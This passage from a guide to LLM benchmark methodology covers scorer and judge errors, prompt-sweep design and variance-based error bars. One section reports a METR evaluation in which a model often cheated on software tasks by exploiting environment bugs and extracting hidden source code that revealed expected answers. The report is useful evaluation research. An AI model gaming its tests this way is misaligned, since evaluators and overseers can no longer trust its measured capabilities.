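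A cleaner test is to keep the model's replies fixed and change only the scorer. Hasan and Lwowski did this in *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), using benchmarks made up of questions about images. The official scorer for one of them, ScienceQA, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both forms raised Llama-3.2-11B's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

Scorers can also give credit when a model hasn't answered the question. On MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial parts, one model answered a yes-or-no question with "The object is a nail." When the official scorer can't find a choice in a reply, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. Here it picked "Yes", which was the correct answer. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under this rule, compared with 44.4% when such replies were counted as wrong. The rule made no difference for the three models that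 always replied with a clear letter.

A scorer can still mark a reply incorrectly when the reply contains a clear letter. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, gave a readable answer to every MMAD question but often repeated the options while reasoning. It scored 78.4% when the scorer used the last letter in the reply and 68.9% when it used the first. MMAD's code contains both rules.

### Splitting a spread into its two parts

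A tester can separate scoring errors from changes in the model's answers without running the model again, provided the raw replies are available. The first step is to save every reply in full and log how it was scored. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sets a good example by recording whether a pattern or an LLM judge marked each reply, or whether it stayed unscored. The log should also show whether the reply hit the length limit, because a truncated reply needs a new run with a higher limit rather than a better parser.

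Evaluators need to measure the share of unparsed replies separately for each template and benchmark. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed to parse 0.1% of Llama-3-8B's replies to ARC-Challenge but 25.2% of its replies to GPQA.

Next, someone should read a sample of replies from every template, including replies that the scorer parsed without trouble, since a count of unparsed replies would miss errors like the one with the reasoning model. Hasan and Lwowski show the reader the question, the options and the full reply, but not the answer key or the scorer's mark. The reader records which option, if any, the reply gives as its final answer. Two people who did this independently agreed on 38 of 40 replies. Mixing the templates helps keep the reader from expecting more errors from one of them. If a random sample of n replies contains no scoring errors, the true error rate could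 still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a template with 50 sampled replies and no errors, that limit is about 6%.

The third step is to score all the saved replies again with a second scorer, such as a more lenient rule or an LLM judge. Where the two scorers disagree, the hand-checked sample can show which is right. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, computes a strict and a lenient score from the same replies. The strict scorer accepts only a letter inside a specified tag, while the lenient one also accepts a bare letter or a phrase such as "the answer is B". This step doesn't work for benchmarks that score option probabilities, because there are no written replies.

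If A(c) is the share of answers under configuration c that are really correct, the reported score is

S(c) = A(c) − u(c) + o(c)

where u(c) is the share of replies that are correct but marked wrong, and o(c) is the share that are wrong but marked correct. Suppose a tester runs 200 questions like the buffer question under two templates. Template 1 asks for a letter, and template 2 asks for a short explanation. The numbers are invented.

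| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct by the original scorer | 156 (78%) | 124 (62%) |
| Correct but marked wrong | 4 | 28 |
| Wrong but marked correct | 0 | 2 |
| Really correct | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) |

Only 5 points of the reported 16-point spread come from changes in the model's answers. The other 11 come from the scorer, which often missed replies such as "so the pH is 4.8".

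The 5 points are a net figure, so the tester should also compare the corrected marks question by question. If 18 answers went from correct to wrong under template 2 and another 8 went from wrong to correct, the model's correctness changed on 26 questions (13%). With more than two templates, the tester should calculate the spread separately from the original and corrected marks, because the correction may change which templates score highest and lowest.

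Rescoring can also rule out the scorer as the cause. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that model rankings differed between Korean and English questions. To test whether poor extraction of Korean answers explained the difference, the researchers improved the extraction and rescored the replies. The rankings barely changed.

Checking a scorer by hand on one prompt template doesn't validate it for another. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) makes this point about answer formats, after finding a 64-point difference in accuracy between multiple-choice and free-form versions of its test.

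### Errors made by the judge

An LLM judge that produces steady scores is not necessarily accurate. A judge that marked at random would give every template about the same score. More generally, if a judge rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share e of wrong ones, and both rates are the same for two templates, the difference in judged scores is

J(c₁) − J(c₂) = (A(c₁) − A(c₂)) × (1 − f − e)

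so the judge's errors shrink the real difference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, people considered 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, but the judge accepted only 62.1%. It rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a real 10-point difference between templates would look like 8.2 points.

If the judge's error rate varies by template, scores can differ even when the model's accuracy doesn't. Suppose 72% of answers are correct under both templates, but the judge rejects 15% of the correct ones under the first and 5% under the second. The scores will differ by about 7 points. This could easily happen when one template produces terse answers that the judge marks as incomplete.

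In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge agreed closely with student raters on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). On NarrativeQA, which has free-form answers, kappa was only 0.67, although the students also agreed less with one another there. Judges seem to be least reliable on free-form answers, where testers need them most.

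Judges can also mark too generously, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found with people's written solutions to maths problems. In two of its examples, the judge identified the student's main mistake but still gave too many marks.

The judge's prompt is also part of the configuration. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 219 points more than the strictest. Rewording the marking instructions left the judges' ranking from strict to lenient mostly unchanged for the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not for the English ones (0.56). Moving to a newer version of a judge changed scores by up to 133 points. Averaging repeated judgements made the scores more consistent but didn't remove the judge's bias.

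When a judge compares two answers, the order in which it sees them can affect its choice. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Having judges write out their criteria first reduced this kind of inconsistency by 16.1%. Scoring errors should usually be smaller in a benchmark with short, definite answers, because matching a reply to an answer key requires much less judgement than grading an essay or choosing the better of two answers.

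A tester can measure the judge's effect on scores by marking the same saved replies with two wordings of the judge's prompt and with judges from two companies. If the spread across templates changes noticeably, the judge is causing some of it, and the total error has to include the choice of judge. Recording the exact version of the judge and keeping a fixed set of replies to mark again after any update also helps to detect changes in its marking. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes.

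### When the scoring rule decides the result

Hand-checking can show that a reply contains no answer, but not how the benchmark should score it. INCLUDE-2.0 gives such replies zero, while *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* leaves multiple-choice replies out of the total if the judge can't resolve them either. Leaving them out will inflate the score of a model that fails to answer mainly on the hardest questions, but counting them as wrong treats a formatting failure as a lack of knowledge.

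A much larger disagreement of this kind arose in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code revealing the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

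| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible default because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, though it may still be able to. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming either success or failure, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval is wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, but publishing all of them was more informative than publishing only the standard one.

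METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt could therefore change the time horizon a lot without changing what the model can do, so anyone comparing prompts on tasks like these should report the cheating rate for each prompt.

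## Choosing and running a set of prompts

A prompt sweep runs the same items under several templates, or with changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning. If the scorer can parse every reply, the result depends mostly on which prompts the tester includes. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) that a sweep replaces the problem of choosing one prompt with that of choosing a set. A median over 100 templates describes only those 100, and if 80 of them differ only in punctuation, it mostly describes the effect of punctuation.

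### Whose prompts the result should cover

Before writing any variants, a tester needs to decide whose prompts the result should represent. If the goal is to find out whether another laboratory would get the same score, the set should contain templates that researchers use, such as those in public codebases. For a product, the wording of ordinary users matters more, and the best source is real messages or questions that people have written for the test. Testing how a model handles hurried typing requires messages with the mistakes left in.

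This choice also affects how to interpret the results. Maia Polo and colleagues treat the median score across templates as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5th percentile as what an unskilled user might get. That interpretation is valid only if the set includes prompts like the ones those people write. If researchers wrote all the templates, the 5th percentile only shows how a poor researcher-written template scores.

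How often people use each kind of prompt also matters. If nine users in ten type a question without any instructions, a set whose prompts all include instructions will misrepresent them. One sentence is usually enough to define the population of prompts, for example "English templates that a researcher might write for a four-option science test, without worked examples".

### Generating the variants

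To vary the layout, a tester can use a format grammar, a set of rules for assembling prompts from interchangeable parts. In the grammar that Sclar and colleagues wrote for their 2023 experiment, each field has a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and a slot for the text. The software can change the separator, the capital letters, the spacing between fields and the labels of listed options, which come in six numbering systems and several kinds of bracket. It could turn the first of these layouts into the second:

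```
Question: <text>
Options: (A) <text> (B) <text> (C) <text> (D) <text>
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - <text>
OPTIONS - [i] <text> [ii] <text> [iii] <text> [iv] <text>
ANSWER -
```

Some rules keep a reformatted prompt coherent. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any mention of "A or B" in the instruction must change too. Separators that matched in the original layout must change together. If the fields share a line, a line break can't separate a descriptor from its text.

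The grammar doesn't change any words, so it can't test how rewording affects a model's performance. It also produces some layouts that few people would write, such as fields with double colons. Testers can't save money by trying a few formats and assuming that similar ones score similarly. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, with one small change at each step, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of the chains, which is what random ordering would give. Drawing formats at random from the whole grammar is therefore better than starting with one format and exploring its neighbours.

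A tester can vary wording by paraphrasing the instruction or the questions. Paraphrased questions take much more work to check, because each item has its own question while all items share the same instruction. For *DOVE*, a large public collection of sweep results, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) wrote and verified 13 instruction templates per dataset, drawing on established benchmarks and earlier paraphrase studies. Generating prompts with a language model takes less work. Maia Polo and colleagues got 100 prompts for an LLM judge by generating 10,000 with ChatGPT and deleting those that were too similar to one another.

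Model-written paraphrases may make the questions easier and so hide a weakness, partly because models may prefer text written by models, as Romanou and colleagues suggest. A tester can check for this by having people paraphrase some of the same questions and comparing the two sets of scores.

Injected noise imitates careless typing. By default, Brittlebench splits or merges words with a probability of 30% each, or inserts runs of up to ten spaces. As Romanou and colleagues added more typos, the accuracy of two large models fell fairly steadily, but extra spaces and line breaks at the ends of the prompt often made little difference. Combining two kinds of change lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by up to about 45 points, and the size of the drop depended on which change came first. A result for "noisy prompts" is therefore hard to interpret unless the amount and type of noise are reported with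 it. Artificial noise also misses much of what people do when they type quickly, such as abbreviating or leaving out half the question. Measuring the error rate in real messages and matching it would at least make the noise level realistic.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

Brittlebench counts a change to a question as meaning-preserving even if it alters the tone and formality. Romanou and colleagues reduced the risk of errors by stopping the software from adding typos to equations, and then checked the altered questions.

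They then focused on the four changes most likely to damage a question: typos, missing small words, merged words and split words. For each combination of change and benchmark, three experts compared 35 altered questions with the originals. They decided whether each question had lost anything crucial and, if so, whether the damage was to a negation or logical word, a mathematical expression, or a scientific constant or keyword. GPT-5, the LLM judge, followed the same procedure on 100 questions per combination. Its agreement with the experts was 94%, which is about as good as one could expect given that the experts agreed with one another on 89% of their judgements.

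The five failures that GPT-5 found came from damage to important words or symbols. For example, splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous. All five came from two benchmarks and two types of change, so they covered at most four combinations, or 400 questions. The average failure rate across those combinations was therefore at least 1.25%, compared with 0.2% overall. That is still low, but the difference is a reason for testers to report failures for each combination separately.

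Three people rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers had included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to check that raters would use the lower end of the scale. This is a good precaution when nearly everything deserves a high mark. They also had GPT-4o rate its own paraphrases, but its ratings correlated only moderately with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.45). A model from another company would have been a better choice.

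An automatic similarity score cannot replace these checks. The altered questions in Brittlebench had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical, but a question that loses the word "not" can also score very high.

Changing only the template takes less work because the questions stay the same. A tester can fill each template with a few items and read the resulting prompts, looking for instructions that mention the wrong labels. If a template changes the order of the answer options, the tester also has to update the answer key.

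### Keeping the task the same

A new template can also change the task. "Think step by step" lets the model work through the problem before answering, and a request for JSON tests whether it can produce JSON. If only some templates in a sweep include these requests, the spread in scores will mix their effects with those of wording and layout.

Brittlebench uses the same system instruction for all its multiple-choice questions. The model may reason first but must put its final letter inside a specified tag, and the scorer reads only that tag. This keeps the opportunity to reason and the answer format the same.

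Each of these factors that a tester wants to study should have its own set of prompts. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) has three sets of templates for GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. The templates differ by a few words or characters in one set, in style but not meaning in another, and only in how strongly they encourage reasoning in the last. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) similarly varies the answer format, with matched multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open-ended versions of each question. Averaging scores across these versions would make little sense, because guessing earns 50% on true/false questions and almost nothing on open-ended ones.

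*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) compares two prompt formats while holding almost everything else fixed. It tests three small models on 320 events, presenting each text both as raw text and as a user's chat message. The text, questions, answer options and scoring rule stay the same, and the two Qwen models run with reasoning mode off. In the Qwen models, the effect under study was 1.30 and 1.01 log-probability units smaller with the chat format. In the Llama model, the difference was 0.10, with a 95% interval that included zero. Since so little else changed, the chat format is the likely cause of the Qwen differences.

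Prompt length can also vary between templates. Mehta padded every prompt to the same number of characters and recorded the number of tokens. Recording the length is sensible, but padding can itself lower scores, as Brittlebench's results with quotation marks show.

### Fixing the set before seeing scores

Testers should decide what counts as an unnatural template, and remove any that qualify, before they see any scores. If a tester runs 25 templates, sees that five scored badly, and then removes those five as unnatural, the benchmark will look more robust, even if the decision is reasonable.

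A short trial on spare items can catch templates that don't work, for instance because the replies hit the length limit. The tester should then save the final list of templates with the random seed, the exclusion rules and the planned summary. Ulurmak and Kurban list the minimum to publish: the exact template, the decoding settings, the policy on item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining the scores. If a template later turns out to be faulty, reporting the results with and without it is better than quietly dropping it.

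*Positions Are Not Facts* compared formats using a protocol specified in advance, but discloses that its authors had already seen other results on the same data. The disclosure is useful because prior knowledge of the data can influence which comparison researchers choose.

### Searching for the best and worst formats

Testing 1,000 items in each of 320 formats requires 320,000 replies. FormatSpread, the search procedure from the 2023 experiment, reduces this number by concentrating on formats that could be the best or the worst.

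It treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and each play runs that format on a small batch of items it hasn't been tried on yet. It uses half the budget to look for the highest-scoring format and the other half to look for the lowest.

To choose the next format, FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling. For each format i, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy and draws one value at random:

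θᵢ ~ Beta(αᵢ + Sᵢ, βᵢ + Nᵢ − Sᵢ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of items tried with that format, Sᵢ is the number answered correctly, and αᵢ and βᵢ describe the starting estimate. The format with the highest draw gets the next batch. A format whose accuracy is uncertain sometimes gets a high draw, so it still gets tried, while one that has repeatedly done badly is rarely chosen.

Sclar and colleagues set β to 5 and choose α so that the starting estimate equals the accuracy x of the benchmark's original format:

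α = 5x / (1 − x)

(They don't let α fall below 1.1.) If the original format scores 75%, α is 15, and every format starts with Beta(15, 5), which has a mean of 15/20 = 0.75. Suppose one format then gets a batch of 20 items and the model answers 11 correctly and 9 incorrectly. Its distribution becomes

Beta(15 + 11, 5 + 9) = Beta(26, 14)

with a mean of 26/40 = 0.65. The standard deviation also falls, from about 9 points to 7. This format is now less likely to get the next batch in the search for the best. When the search for the worst begins, the lowest draw wins instead, and the format starts from Beta(26, 14), so the earlier replies aren't wasted.

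In a test with 320 formats and 51,200 replies, an average of 160 per format, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value. Splitting the replies evenly across formats came within 4 points, and Upper Confidence Bound, another bandit method, came within 11. An adaptive search can therefore be less accurate than an even split.

These figures come from scoring the chosen formats again on all the data, and other testers should do the same. Scores from the search itself are biased, because a format can rank first by being tested on easy batches. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, and that rankings were especially unstable with small budgets. A tester may therefore estimate the spread well but misidentify the best format.

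Thompson sampling also favours high scores during the search, which doesn't help a tester who only wants the final answer. Newer "pure-exploration" methods drop that goal. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) describes methods for choosing prompts on several measures at once, and reports that they consistently beat an even split on a summarisation task with Llama-3. The gains can be small. With Gemma-7B on the same task, the better of the two methods raised the quality measure from 0.1105 to 0.1147 at the smallest budget and from 0.1173 to 0.1195 at the largest. These methods are designed to find good prompts, so a tester would have to adapt them to find the worst.

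### Estimating the whole distribution

FormatSpread stops testing ordinary formats early, so it gives little information about them. PromptEval, introduced by Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the score of every template in the set. In a grid with a row for each template and a column for each item, it runs the model on a small share of the cells and predicts the rest.

The simplest version comes from educational testing, where it is known as the Rasch model. The probability of a correct answer depends on the quality of the template minus the difficulty of the item:

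P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(tᵢ − dⱼ)))

Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers item j correctly with template i, tᵢ is the template's quality for that model, and dⱼ is the item's difficulty. With a template of quality 1.0, the model has a 69% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0.2 and a 38% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 1.5. Fitting the formula to the observed cells is an ordinary logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop.

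The sampling rule keeps the grid balanced. At each step, the software picks a template with the fewest replies so far, breaking ties at random. It then picks an item that has appeared least often among those not yet tried with that template. Purely random sampling would leave some templates with very few replies.

The estimated score of template i then combines the observed marks with predictions for the missing cells:

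Ŝᵢ = (1/J) × (Σ observed Yᵢⱼ + Σ predicted P(Yᵢⱼ = 1))

where J is the number of items. Sorting these estimates gives the median and any other quantile. A tester can also describe each template by its features, such as the number of colons or a numerical summary of its text, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones. This generally improved accuracy, although simple feature counts did badly on one of the three benchmarks tested.

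On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles over 100 templates from 2% of the grid, the equivalent of running two templates in full. Maia Polo and colleagues give a slightly more cautious range of two to four full runs in their conclusion. The middle of the distribution is much easier to estimate than the ends. On individual tasks, 200 replies were often enough for the median, but the 5th and 95th percentiles needed more. PromptEval's advantage over simple averages was also smaller with about a fifth as many templates (20 on MMLU).

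Its main weakness is the assumption that an item's difficulty is the same for every template. A layout that causes problems only with long questions would break this assumption, and the predictions for that layout could be too high or too low. Testers can check for this by leaving some observed cells out of the fit and comparing them with the predictions.

The same method can measure sensitivity to a judge's prompt. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 prompts for judging four models of similar ability, the models' ranking changed with 36% of the prompts. PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores from about 2% of the possible judgements.

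FormatSpread is better for measuring the gap between the best and worst formats. PromptEval is better for finding typical performance or comparing models over a whole set of prompts. PromptEval can also send all its requests at once, whereas a bandit search such as FormatSpread's needs the results of each batch before choosing the next.

### Reusing DOVE

A tester can try out a sampling plan on existing data before paying for new replies. Habba and colleagues took 100 items from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varied five parts of the prompt.

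| Part of the prompt | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Option labels | 6 |
| Separator between options | 7 |
| Order of options | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 13 |
| Worked examples (none or five) | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 6,552 prompts per item. DOVE contains about 250 million replies from open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Producing them took around 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost over $25,000 from a cloud provider.

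Someone planning a sweep could estimate the median or spread from a small sample of DOVE and compare it with the value from all the replies. Habba and colleagues ran a similar test of ways to choose a good prompt. They found that choosing the best version of each part separately, by its average score across versions of the other parts, worked better than choosing the best complete prompt in the sample. Choosing a complete prompt became reliable only after tens of millions of replies, probably because each complete prompt's score is based on far fewer replies than the average for one version of a part.

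DOVE also stores the full text of each reply, its log-probabilities and the method used to mark it. These records are useful for checking the scores, because the scorer picks the option closest in meaning to the reply and so, like the MMAD scorer, could give credit for a reply that contains no answer.

For most purposes, it would be better to analyse option order separately. One of the option orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100% without knowing anything. This may help explain why one OLMo model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ranged from 1% to 99%.

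DOVE can't show which prompts will suit a new model. Even among the models it covers, one model did best with Greek letters as option labels, while Mistral did better with two other kinds of label.

### A budget for 1,000 items and 20 templates

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice items, and its developers want to know whether a model's score would hold up with other researchers' templates. They could combine four instruction wordings with five layouts to make 20 templates, then average over layouts to compare wordings and over wordings to compare layouts. If they read five completed prompts for each template, they would check 100 prompts before starting the sweep.

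| Plan | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every template on every item | 20,000 | All 20 scores on the full benchmark |
| Every template on the same 200 random items | 4,000 | A direct comparison of templates, but a less certain overall score |
| A balanced sample with PromptEval | 4,000 | Estimates of all 20 scores that draw on every item |
| FormatSpread, then its two chosen templates on every item | Up to 6,000 | The likely highest and lowest scores |

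The full sweep costs $200 at one cent per reply, and at that price there is little reason to use a more complicated method. Long tasks with tools can cost a dollar per reply, which raises the total to $20,000.

With only 4,000 replies, the balanced sample tests each template on 200 items and each item with four templates. Simple averages would be misleading because different templates get different items. Even if all 20 templates had a true score of 75%, chance alone would produce a spread of about 10 points in their averages. PromptEval corrects for some templates getting harder items, but it has to estimate 1,020 quantities (1,000 item difficulties and 20 template qualities) from those replies.

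Using the same 200 items for every template avoids that problem. If switching between two templates doesn't change the answers, their scores will match, apart from any randomness in the replies. This makes it the better plan for comparing 20 templates with few model calls, while PromptEval becomes more attractive with 100 or more templates.

FormatSpread could use 2,000 replies to search for the best template and 2,000 to search for the worst, in batches of 20. Finishing the run on the two chosen templates would take up to 2,000 more. This saves at least 70% of the replies needed for a full run, but with only 20 templates, it gives up a lot of information about the other 18.

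Either plan should include a second run of one unchanged template, which adds 1,000 replies to the full sweep or 200 to the smaller one. Comparing the two runs shows how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same.

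## Turning a prompt sweep into an estimate and an error bar

A prompt sweep gives one score per template. The tester then has to reduce those scores to one or two numbers and estimate how far those numbers could be from the true values.

### Matching the summary to its use

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. For a developer who builds a product around one fixed template, they recommend the highest score, because the developer can search for the template that works best. For a company presenting a new model, they recommend the mean over many paraphrased instructions, so that a few unusual ones don't decide the result. They also propose a combined score for people choosing a model for a chatbot or another product with many uses:

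saturation = 1 − (maximum − mean)

combined score = saturation × maximum

Suppose model A scores 90% with its best template and 60% on average, while model B scores 80% and 76%. A's combined score is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 and B's is 0.96 × 0.80 = 0.77, so B looks like the safer choice. But the combined score would also rank a model that scored 65% with every template above A, and many developers would disagree with that ranking. Publishing the maximum and the mean separately lets readers choose their own weighting.

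| What the reader wants to know | Summary to report |
|---|---|
| How well the model usually does with prompts like these | Mean or median |
| What someone with an unlucky prompt would get | 5th or 10th percentile |
| How well the model does with a prompt chosen for it | Best template, scored again on new items |
| How much the choice of template matters | Standard deviation, or the spread with the number of templates |
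| Whether one model's lead over another holds | Share of templates under which it leads |
| Whether a whole ranking holds | Rank correlation between templates |

The mean's error bar is simple to compute, but the median is less sensitive to one broken template. If 19 templates score 75% and another scores 15% because the scorer can't parse the replies, the mean is 72% and the median is 75%. A gap this large is a reason to read the replies before reporting either number.

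The choice of summary can change which model looks best. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 language tasks. On most tasks, the three models that did best with the benchmark's original instruction weren't the three with the best mean or the best maximum. On one benchmark, LLaMA-based models matched those based on T5, an older Google model, when each got its best instruction. The LLaMA-based models had lower means because they did badly with many paraphrases.

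To measure whether templates agree on a ranking, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every template ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common:

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of templates, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of those sums. Suppose four templates rank three models, and the rank sums are 5, 8 and 11. The squared differences from the average of 8 add up to 18, so W = 12 × 18 / (16 × 24) = 0.56. With many templates, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

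W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. On 15 of these 25 tasks, at least two templates ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This result overstates the instability, because 200 templates form 19,900 pairs and each template's score came from only 100 samples, so a few pairs would produce very different rankings by chance. W is more informative than the most extreme pair because it uses every template.

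### Why the spread grows with the number of prompts

A tester who tries more templates will usually find a higher maximum and a lower minimum, even though the model hasn't changed. If template scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of K templates beats the average by

σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

on average, where the Zs are random draws from a standard bell curve. The expected spread is twice that. The table shows the result when σ is 3 percentage points.

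| Templates tried | Best template's expected lead over the mean | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The spread between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of templates, so a spread of 11 points from 20 templates and one of 15 points from 100 can come from equally sensitive models. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, so it is better for comparing sweeps of different sizes. A low percentile doesn't keep falling as the minimum does, but estimating it takes many templates. With only 20, the 5th percentile is roughly the lowest score.

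The best template's lead is also partly luck, as with the search scores in FormatSpread, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check their chosen template on new samples. The same formula applies when a company tests many versions of a system privately and publishes only the best score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) uses it to estimate how much such a company could gain from noise alone.

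### The error of a mean score

The usual error bar for a benchmark score accounts for the choice of items and for chance variation in the answers, but not for the choice of template. To include it, write the mark on item i with template v as

Yᵢᵥ = μ + aᵢ + bᵥ + eᵢᵥ

where μ is the average over all the items and templates that the result should represent. The term aᵢ is how much easier or harder item i is than average, and bᵥ is how much template v raises or lowers scores across the board. Everything else goes into eᵢᵥ, including chance differences between runs and cases where a template helps with some items and hurts with others.

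Suppose the tester makes C calls to the model, using N items equally often and V templates equally often. The mean score then contains an average of N values of a, an average of V values of b and an average of C values of e. An average of k independent values has a variance equal to the variance of one value divided by k. Since the three terms are independent, their variances add:

Var(mean) = Var(a)/N + Var(b)/V + Var(e)/C

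The standard error is the square root of this. The formula assumes that each item is run at most once with each template. Repeating a call averages out random variation between runs, but not the effect of how well a template suits a particular item, so Messing gives these two parts of e separate terms.

Take an invented benchmark where the item variance Var(a) is 0.15, the prompt variance Var(b) is 0.0009 and the remainder Var(e) is 0.05. The standard deviation across templates is √0.0009, or 3 points, and the model's average score is about 72%. With 1,000 items and one template,

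Var(mean) = 0.15/1,000 + 0.0009/1 + 0.05/1,000 = 0.0011

and the standard error is 3.3 points. The usual formula leaves out the middle term and gives 1.4 points. A tester who used it would report 72% plus or minus 2.8 points, when the 95% interval should be plus or minus 6.5.

| Plan | Calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one template | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 items, one template | 10,000 | 3.0 |
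| 1,000 items, ten templates, 100 different items for each | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 100 items, each with all ten templates | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 items, each with all ten templates | 10,000 | 1.6 |

Running ten times as many items on a single template barely reduces the error, because the prompt variance is still divided by one. Spreading the original 1,000 calls over ten templates halves the error without adding any calls. Most of the benefit comes from the first few templates. A hundred would reduce the error only to about 1.4 points, and someone would have to write and check them all.

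With 1,000 calls, using the same 100 items for every template is the worst plan for estimating the overall score, but using the same items is the best way to compare templates. A tester who wants to do both needs enough items to keep the first term small.

The choice of template matters so much because every item shares it. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that chance variation averages out over items only if it affects each item separately. Wang gives the random seed used to train a model as an example of variation that doesn't average out, because it affects all the model's answers together. A shared template has the same effect. If every item had its own randomly drawn template, V would equal N, and the usual formula would be almost exactly right.

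Messing shows the consequence with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Three LLM judges marked 4,676 of these contests using five prompts. With 100 contests, intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts about as often as they should, but with 2,000 contests they did so only 78% of the time. The extra data only narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt.

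### Getting the variances from a sweep

If every template has run on the same N items, the variances come from simple averages. The tester takes each mark, subtracts its item's average and its template's average, and adds back the overall average. Squaring the results, adding them up and dividing by (N − 1)(V − 1) gives Var(e). The variance of the template scores is then approximately

Var(b) + Var(e)/N

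so subtracting Var(e)/N leaves the prompt variance. Suppose 20 templates run on 200 items, their scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points (a variance of 0.00115), and Var(e) is 0.05. The prompt variance is 0.00115 − 0.05/200 = 0.0009, and the true standard deviation across templates is 3 points. The item variance comes from the item averages in the same way, by subtracting Var(e)/V. If a result comes out negative, zero is the sensible estimate.

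The number of templates limits how accurately a sweep can estimate the spread in scores across prompts. If template scores are normally distributed and four templates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 1.7 to 11 points. With 20 templates and the same measured standard deviation, it is 2.3 to 4.4. Prompt variance can't be estimated from a single template, however many items are tested.

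Templates also have to be reasonably independent. The previous section's 20 templates combine four wordings with five layouts. If wording causes nearly all the variation, the sweep effectively contains only four prompts. With a prompt variance of 0.0009, the prompts' contribution to the standard error would then be 1.5 points (dividing the variance by 4) rather than 0.7 (dividing by 20). Treating wording and layout as separate sources of variance avoids understating the error in this way.

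Statistical software can estimate all the variances together with a mixed model, which treats items and templates as random draws from larger populations. A mixed model is also the practical choice when the grid is incomplete. Messing treats judges and temperatures as fixed because testers usually choose them on purpose.

### Deciding what to generalise to

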